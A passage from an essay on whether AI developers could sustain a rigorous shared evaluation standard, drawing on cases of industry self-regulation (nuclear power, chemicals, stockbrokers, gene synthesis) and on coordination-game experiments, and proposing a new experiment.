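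The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over nuclear plant operators, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice shared its assessment of a member with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. According to slides from a 2011 talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives led to INPO getting more authority.

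Reactor safety and reliability then improved a great deal. INPO's head told World Nuclear News (*Nuclear the example for safety culture*) that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by the time he spoke. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees calls the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

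How much of this was due to INPO is uncertain, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and there were no American reactors outside INPO for comparison. Outsiders also can't inspect INPO's reports, and the campaign group NukeWatch complains that this confidentiality has reduced what the public can learn about nuclear safety.

Even if INPO deserves most of the credit, it had an easier task than a body for AI developers would have. In a presentation at Stanford, INPO's Ellis listed several advantages: the operators mostly served different regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. An AI developer would be much less willing to let 20 engineers from its competitors inspect an unreleased model.

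### Chemical manufacturers without penalties

Chemical companies had a similar reputation problem. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. People who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for the failures of others.

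The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which it made compulsory for its members in 1989. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Members had to work on reducing pollution, for example, but each chose its own target. They assessed their own progress and reported the results to the association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, though one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for this by the time King and Lenox studied the programme.

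King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on toxic chemical emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size in its branch of the industry would normally emit.

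Companies that polluted more than expected were already more likely to be members. Membership may have been most useful to them because it gave them some protection from criticism. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure of pollution.

The negative effect is less certain than the lack of a positive one. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

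The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, mostly among companies that had not joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to these companies. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit to the public.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for dirtier companies being more likely to join the programme. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it.

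Membership may have improved safety, at least at first. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents over those years. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in their own data for 1995 to 2010. The early benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

### Adding outside certification

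Responsible Care relied on members' word for a long time. In 1992, a campaign group called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. The association introduced reviews by other members in 1996, but these weren't audits. In 2002 it approved certification by outsiders. From 2005, members had to obtain a certificate and renew it every three years.

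This change makes Responsible Care unusually informative, because researchers could compare the programme with and without an outside checker. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. An earlier draft had been more favourable, according to the 2014 paper by Li and colleagues. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either.

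Both studies could still have missed a small benefit. But certification would plausibly change little, because the certifiers checked members' management practices, and a company can have good procedures on paper and still pollute a lot. An AI audit could likewise change little if the auditor only confirmed that a developer had a testing policy and followed it.

Inspection helps only if lapses are penalized, and the penalty must be larger when inspectors miss more lapses. In the first payoff table, a penalty of just over 4 makes strictness risk-dominant if inspectors detect every lapse. If they detect only half, the penalty must exceed 8.

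### Stockbrokers who can't leave

FINRA, the model for Google's proposed AI standards body, has the compulsory membership and penalties that Responsible Care lacked. It sets rules for how brokers treat customers and handle money, and examines brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its decisions.

Brokers have a public record that follows them from one employer to the next. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to study American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many found new ones in the industry, often at firms where misconduct was already more common.

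These results show that some brokers reoffend despite compulsory membership and real penalties. They also suggest that staff ties can group people with similar standards, as may happen among AI developers. They don't show that FINRA is ineffective, because there is no comparable group of brokers without it, and misconduct might be much more common if nobody could be fined or barred.

### Gene-synthesis companies

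Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders. Together, the five companies made 80% of all synthesized genes at the time, GEN reported.

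Members of the gene synthesis consortium screen their customers and check every gene ordered against a database of dangerous pathogens, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The founders had consulted the FBI and other government agencies for more than three years, according to a press release of the same title from ATUM, one of the founders. They invited other companies to join but could not require them to.

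The consortium grew from 5 members to 23 by 2022. Before joining, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that it doesn't have to pass another test afterwards. In February 2026, screening was still voluntary in the United States, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) estimated that the consortium had a majority of the world's capacity.

Majority participation is less reassuring here than it would be for many standards. If suppliers with 80% of the market screened their orders, a terrorist could still look for one that didn't, which makes this close to a weakest-link game. Some companies outside the consortium may screen too, which would leave a terrorist fewer suppliers to choose from.

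Even the members' screening accuracy is hard to judge. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a working group from the consortium began to build a common set of test sequences more than a decade after the companies agreed on the protocol. Before that, they had no common way to measure how well each company was meeting the standard. The range of biological risks is wide, and it isn't always clear which sequences should count as dangerous.

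### Which conditions went with compliance

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Stockbrokers | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ties between firms** | Shared reputation, accident costs, insurer and inspectors | Shared reputation and trade association | Competition for customers and staff | Shared risk of misuse |
| **What the standard requires** | Excellence in running a plant, beyond the law | Management practices, with no fixed emissions target | Rules on conduct and finances | Screening of orders and customers |
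| **Who checks** | INPO staff and other operators | The companies themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | FINRA, with government oversight | The consortium, when a company joins |
| **What happens to a firm that falls short** | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, suspension, possible action by the NRC | No expulsions in the early years | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No required retest |
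| **Measured results** | Large improvements, but no comparison group | No improvement in emissions relative to non-members; mixed results on accidents | Repeat misconduct, but no comparison group | No established measure of accuracy |

Penalties from outside the trade association seem to be the most important difference between INPO and Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who understand the firms well enough to judge them but don't compete with them. King's summary of the research, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), adds that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

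Penalties from outside the industry also reduce a legal difficulty. Competition law limits how far a trade association can punish its members, which was one reason for lenient enforcement in the chemical industry. An insurer can charge a dangerous plant more, or a regulator can close it, without the plant's competitors having to agree to punish it. A body such as SAFA could try something similar by giving its findings to insurers and government agencies.

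Having few members may help an industry regulate itself, but it is not enough. The gene-synthesis consortium began with five companies and still didn't require members to prove repeatedly that their screening worked. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had more members but inspected them regularly, and those members had more to lose if one of them failed.

It also matters who writes the standard. The American Petroleum Institute set many of the safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying for oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, an industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. The government had copied many of them into its regulations, which therefore had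 the same weakness. INPO, by contrast, says it does no lobbying or publicity to promote nuclear power.

### Limits of the comparison

Four cases can't show which of these conditions is essential. INPO differed from Responsible Care in its inspections, penalties, number of firms, amount of competition and the government's role. An AI standards body that copied only the inspections might get INPO's results, Responsible Care's or neither.

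The cases aren't a random sample either. INPO is famous because people consider it a success, while people are unlikely to write books about industry schemes that collapse early. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes arise in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. Such industries may face stricter regulation anyway, which alone could improve their safety.

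Each industry also had something easier to measure than the capabilities of an AI model. Inspectors can count reactor shutdowns, regulators can add up pounds of arsenic, and customers usually notice eventually when a broker has stolen their money. Gene synthesis is the most similar to AI, because experts disagree about what counts as dangerous, but a DNA sequence stays the same from one test to the next. A model's score, however, depends on the testers' budget, so an AI inspector could follow the rules and still miss a dangerous capability.

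## How developers' situation differs from the experiments

Experimenters can change one condition and keep the rest constant, which nobody could do with nuclear operators or chemical companies. But their volunteers face a much simpler situation than AI developers do. Ten differences seem likely to affect whether a rigorous evaluation standard becomes established.

### Payoffs nobody can look up

In most of the experiments, players read their payoffs from a table that stayed the same unless the researchers announced a change. AI developers have to estimate their payoffs, and they disagree about how many customers they would lose in a two-week delay and how likely an accident is. A single incident can also change these estimates, as the Hugging Face attack probably did for OpenAI.

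The researchers also chose which game to run, and results from stag hunts don't apply to a developer that sees its situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Coordination can also fail if a developer only suspects that its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of this, it can be at most 70% sure that the rival will be strict, which is below the 75% threshold in the first payoff table.

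Changing payoffs can improve coordination, depending on which outcomes earn a reward. Brandts and Cooper's small firms kept coordinating after their bonuses ended, but John Hamman, Scott Rick and Roberto Weber found that coordination got worse when they withdrew bonuses. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, relay the explanation that Hamman and colleagues paid only for the best outcomes, while Brandts and Cooper paid for anything above the worst. A government or large customer might therefore get better results by rewarding each improvement in testing than by rewarding only full compliance.

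### Leaders and followers

Players in most of the experiments were equals. Among developers, a leader loses less by pausing, while a follower may see the leader's pause as a chance to catch up. If a follower would earn 20 instead of 14 by being lax against a strict leader, it will be lax whatever the leader does. The leader can work this out, so it will be lax too, even if its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

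Developers may also agree that they need a common test but disagree about whose to use. Broere and colleagues ran 12 sessions in which half of the 20 players preferred blue and half preferred yellow. A player earned 10 points for matching a partner on the preferred colour, 8 for matching on the other colour, and nothing for failing to match. Each session played 20 rounds on each of three networks, and players saw only their own partners' choices.

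On the centralised network, where a few people had most of the ties, nearly everyone ended up on one colour. A computer model in which the best-connected players' preference tends to win predicted that colour in 10 of the 12 sessions, and in the other two the group settled on the other colour. Players on the clustered network usually split about evenly between the two colours. On the random network, six of the 12 sessions had not settled by the end.

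A few well-connected developers could get everyone to adopt the same standard, but it would probably be the one they already preferred. In the experiment, neither colour was harder to choose or better for everyone, so the results are evidence about whose test would win, not about whether that test would be rigorous.

The evidence on unequal payoffs is mixed. Feri and colleagues cite a study by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich in which even tiny differences between two players' payoffs caused a great deal of miscoordination. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated unequal payoffs from conflicting interests and found that people still used labels to coordinate when payoffs were unequal. A standard that benefits some developers more than others may therefore be workable, and disagreement over which test to adopt looks like the bigger obstacle.

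### Tests that rivals can't inspect

Players sometimes learned only the lowest choice in their group, or only their neighbours' choices, but this information was accurate. A player who chose an effort of 3 could not report a 7. An AI developer can come close to such misreporting by announcing that it has tested for biological risk without saying how well.

Outside assessments help only if they are accurate enough. Suppose a developer will be strict only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival is. It starts out 60% sure, and an assessor then reports that the rival is strict. If assessors are right 80% of the time about strict and lax developers alike, the developer should now be 86% sure, and it will be strict. If they are right only 60% of the time, it should be 69% sure and will stay lax. In this example, assessors have to be right at least two thirds of the time to change the developer's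 choice.

Weber's results for groups with uninformed newcomers show that a reliable record can matter a lot. Poor visibility has the small advantage that rivals won't retaliate against lapses they don't notice, but it also gives them less reason to trust one another.

### Newcomers and outsiders

Most experimental groups were closed, whereas a standard among the leading AI developers has to survive new entrants, Chinese developers and open models.

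If eight strict developers matter equally to one another, each has seven strict rivals. Two lax entrants would leave 78% of each developer's rivals strict, above the 75% threshold, but a third would reduce the share to 70%. With the penalty of 5 on laxness, the standard could survive eight lax entrants. Entrants rarely start with as much influence as an established company, so these numbers overstate the danger any one of them poses to the standard. For a risk like biological weapons, though, a single careless entrant could be enough to cause harm.

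### Companies as players

Almost all the players in the experiments so far were individuals. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency gains from team-based coordination*, found in experiments with 1,101 people that teams of three coordinate much more efficiently than individuals. In an earlier version of the paper, with 825 people, five individuals or five teams played 20 rounds together. Team members discussed each choice in an online chat, and each earned what an individual would have earned for it.

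In a weakest-link game with efforts from 1 to 7, the lowest choice averaged 5.8 among teams and 3.9 among individuals. All five players made the same choice in 69% of rounds with teams and 41% with individuals. Teams chose higher efforts from the first round. In a harsher version, where anyone who chose above the minimum earned nothing, the lowest choice averaged 3.4 among teams and 1.3 among individuals, but with only six groups of each kind this difference was not statistically significant. Feri and colleagues' analysis suggests that teams gave more weight to what they could have earned from choices they hadn't made.

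In *Team versus individual behavior in the minimum effort coordination game*, Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So (2015) found that two-person teams did at least as well as individuals when groups stayed together, but that teams widely failed to coordinate when their opponents kept changing. The result for stable groups is encouraging for developers, who mostly face the same competitors each time.

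How a company makes decisions may matter more than the fact that it is a team. Charness and Jackson (2006), in *Group Play in Games and the Role of Consent in Network Formation*, had pairs of people play a stag hunt against other pairs, with partners voting without talking. Each person earned 9 if both pairs hunted stag and 8 for hunting hare, while members of a pair that hunted stag alone earned 1 each. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected earnings only if the other pair was more than 87.5% likely to hunt stag too.

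| Voting rule | Individual votes for stag | Both pairs hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough for stag | 73% | 86% |
| Stag needs both votes | 32% | 13% |

The voting rule makes stag more or less likely even if nobody changes their vote, but people did change their votes, presumably because they expected the rule to affect the other pair too. By analogy, strict testing should be more stable if a company's safety staff can hold up a release on their own and rivals know this. If the sales department or a major investor can overrule them, everyone has reason to expect lax testing.

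Executives also decide on behalf of other people. Charness and Jackson found that about a third of their participants chose differently when a silent partner's earnings also depended on their choice, and about 90% of those who changed took less risk. In a stag hunt, the less risky choice is to hunt hare, which corresponds here to the lax option, so a cautious manager protecting shareholders could well choose it.

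### Few releases and an ageing standard

Feri and colleagues' participants finished 20 rounds in about an hour. A developer makes perhaps a handful of major releases a year, and the effects of a lapse may take months to appear. In the weakest-link experiments, a patient player could persuade a partner by accepting a loss for a round or two, which for a developer could mean two product cycles of lost sales.

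In the experiments, an effort of 7 also means the same thing in the last round as in the first. But a rigorous AI test can soon become easy, as the 32-step cyberattack began to in 2026, so developers have to coordinate again whenever they replace a test.

In one of Feri and colleagues' games, a group's first choices can strongly affect where it ends up. Five players picked numbers from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depended on the middle choice. If players only adapt to the previous round, a group whose first middle choice is 7 or lower moves down until everyone chooses 3 and earns 60. A group that starts at 8 or higher moves up to 12, where everyone earns 112. Individuals' first choices averaged 7.9, almost on the dividing line, while teams' averaged 11.0. A weak first standard could be similarly hard to improve gradually, although developers would have a chance to start again when they replace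 an outdated test.

### Partial knowledge of ties

Some experimenters showed players the whole network. AI developers know their main competitors, but they can't see all the terms of each other's partnerships.

In *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, Zhang and Bolton (2012) told each of 160 people how many partners they had, but not what the rest of the network looked like. Everyone had two or three partners and knew how common each number was. Taking part cost 100 points in some sessions and 130 in others, and paid 80 for each partner who also took part. At the higher cost, a person with two partners gained on average only if each partner was more than 81% likely to take part, compared with 54% for a person with three.

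In the denser networks, where half the players had three partners, more than 90% took part in every round. In the sparser networks, where a quarter of the players had three partners, the share taking part was roughly 50% to 70%. The average number of partners differed only slightly, at 2.5 in the denser networks and 2.25 in the sparser ones. The cost made little difference overall, but participation fell sharply in two of the five groups with sparse networks and the higher cost.

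People can therefore coordinate with only a rough idea of the network, at least when each extra partner raises their possible earnings, as in Charness and colleagues' games. Incomplete knowledge probably hurts developers most if they doubt that coordination is possible, as some of the players in those games did.

### Harm to people outside the game

Broere and colleagues' participants earned about €14 on average. Larger stakes alone would not change the adoption threshold, because multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves it at 0.75. But a developer may refuse to risk a loss that could bankrupt it, even at good odds.

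The players also bore nearly all the consequences themselves, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. In *Coordination with third-party externalities*, Bland and Nikiforakis (2015) added bystanders to coordination games. Players were more willing to give up money to avoid doing a bystander great harm than to avoid a small harm or confer a large benefit. But many seemed to ignore the bystanders when the players' own incentives conflicted with the bystanders' interests.

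*Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, an earlier working paper by Bland and Nikiforakis (2013), reported less encouraging results. Bystanders had a limited effect, and a large majority of participants were willing to harm them for a slightly higher income. Concern for the public may help a rigorous standard a little, but it seems too weak to replace liability or penalties.

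### Governments that may step in

Unlike the players in these experiments, developers have to consider whether a government will change the rules partway through, and that expectation can affect their choices before any law exists. In the first payoff table, strictness becomes risk-dominant once the expected penalty for laxness exceeds 4, so a fine of 12 would be enough if developers thought it more than one-third likely. Developers might also delay adopting a common standard if they expected a law to impose a different one.

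Official statements could have some effect by themselves. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025) let an informed outsider send a public message to two players in conflict. Hawkish messages made aggressive choices more likely, and dovish ones made them less likely. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a public recommendation or a bonus affected teams and individuals similarly when groups stayed together. A president might therefore help by calling for common tests, or do as much harm by dismissing them.

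### Talk within the law

Experimenters usually either forbade players to communicate or let them send messages about what they intended to do. Competition law puts developers somewhere in between, since they can discuss a common test with much less legal risk than a common release date. The team experiments resemble this in one respect, because members could talk freely within their team but not with other teams.

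The legal limits make it harder for developers to reassure a rival about a delay, though that may be when reassurance matters most. They also make it harder for developers to agree on a lax standard, as European carmakers did with diesel exhaust.

### The differences side by side

| Experiments | Developers | Likely effect on a rigorous standard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stable payoffs | Disputed, changing payoffs | Mostly hinders | Theory; experiments with temporary bonuses |
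| Equal players | Leaders and followers | Cuts both ways | Broere and colleagues, on whose choice wins |
| True information about choices | Test quality is hard to see | Hinders | Weber's uninformed newcomers |
| Closed groups | Entrants, foreign and open-model developers | Hinders | Weber's growing groups |
| Individuals | Organisations | Cuts both ways, depending on who can stop a release | Feri and colleagues; Charness and Jackson |
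| Many quick rounds, fixed choices | Few releases, ageing tests | Mostly hinders | Feri and colleagues, on first choices |
| Known network, in some cases | Partly known ties | Cuts both ways | Zhang and Bolton; Charness and colleagues |
| Small stakes for the players | Large possible harm to outsiders | Helps slightly | Bland and Nikiforakis |
| No authority | Governments may step in | Cuts both ways | Evdokimov and Garfagnini |
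| Free or forbidden talk | Talk within legal limits | Hinders joint delays more than joint tests | Experiments with messages; court cases |

More of the differences hinder a rigorous standard than help it, but they aren't equally important, so counting them is a poor way to reach a conclusion. A credible penalty, for example, could outweigh several others.

### What experiments can show about companies

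Many experimenters would reply that they design their games to test mechanisms, not to forecast how an industry will behave. Running a weakest-link game with groups of different sizes shows the effect of group size when other factors are held constant, and using students and a simple payoff table is an advantage for that purpose.

That is a fair defence of the experiments, which can also refute sweeping claims about companies. Seven large groups fell to the lowest effort, which is evidence against the claim that rational players always choose the outcome that is best for all of them. Players can also coordinate on a demanding choice without enforcement, as 12 of the 14 pairs did when they reached the highest effort.

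Applying a mechanism from an experiment to AI developers means predicting that it will work in the same direction for them, whatever the experimenter intended. That direction has sometimes changed from one experiment to the next. For example, teams did well against fixed opponents but badly against changing ones. In Buskens and Snijders' simulations, the effect of extra ties depended on the threshold, which is unknown for AI developers.

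The size of an effect is even less likely to carry over. In the experiments Weber collected, no group of six reached the highest effort in a weakest-link game. America's nuclear operators were a much larger group, yet they improved greatly while inspectors, insurers and a regulator watched them. A prediction of their progress based on the experimental success rate would have been much too pessimistic.

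Studies inside companies can narrow the gap between the experiments and developers' situation. Feri and colleagues describe research by Marc Knez and Duncan Simester on Continental Airlines, which offered all its employees a bonus if it met punctuality targets. Several teams on the ground and in the air had to coordinate for a flight to be on time. A researcher studying AI could look for a large customer that began to require outside tests from some developers before others, and compare how the two groups' testing changed.

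### An experiment that would come closer

A better experiment would include several of the missing conditions but vary only a few, so that researchers could tell which mattered. Six teams of three would each act as a developer for 12 releases. In each team, one member would get a bonus whenever the team was strict, and another would get an equal bonus whenever it was lax. The third would earn only a share of the team's profit. Teams would decide by majority vote, so the third member would usually cast the deciding vote.

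Each team would earn its average payoff against its rivals, based on the first payoff table. Teams would see their earnings only at the end, because earnings would reveal what the other teams had done. Before each release, every team could post one public message. After the fourth and eighth releases, the strict test would expire and two replacements would appear. Two strict teams would then count each other as strict only if they had picked the same replacement. A seventh team would enter after the sixth release.

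The researchers would vary three things:

- **Penalty:** none, or 5 for being lax. Without it, a team does better by being strict only if at least four of its five initial rivals are strict. With it, three are enough.
- **Audits:** after each release, everyone would see a report on whether each team had been strict, and the reports would be right either 60% or 90% of the time.
- **Staff:** in half the groups, nobody would change teams. In the other half, the researchers would pick one of the three roles after every third release and move everyone in that role to a different team at random.

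With 11 groups in each of these eight combinations, the experiment would need 1,848 people, about two-thirds more than Feri and colleagues' published study. It would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that raised the share of groups ending strict from 30% to 60%. Detecting smaller effects, or effects that appeared only in some combinations, would require more groups.

The researchers would still be choosing the payoffs, so they couldn't discover whether real developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. They could, however, make each theory risk being wrong:

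| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Groups become strict in every treatment | Most groups without a penalty end lax, even with accurate audits |
| Risk dominance | Groups become strict with the penalty and lax without it | The penalty makes little difference |
| Adjustment to rivals' past choices | Groups that start above the threshold become strict, and the rest become lax | Groups often end on the opposite side from where they started |
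| Assurance from visible testing | Accurate audits make strictness more common | Groups do equally well with poor audits |
| Influence through staff | Lax teams become strict more often after receiving someone from a strict team than from a lax one | The newcomer's previous team makes no difference |

The random moves would also rule out the explanation that similar teams attract similar people, because nobody would choose where to go. That explanation is hard to rule out in the real industry.
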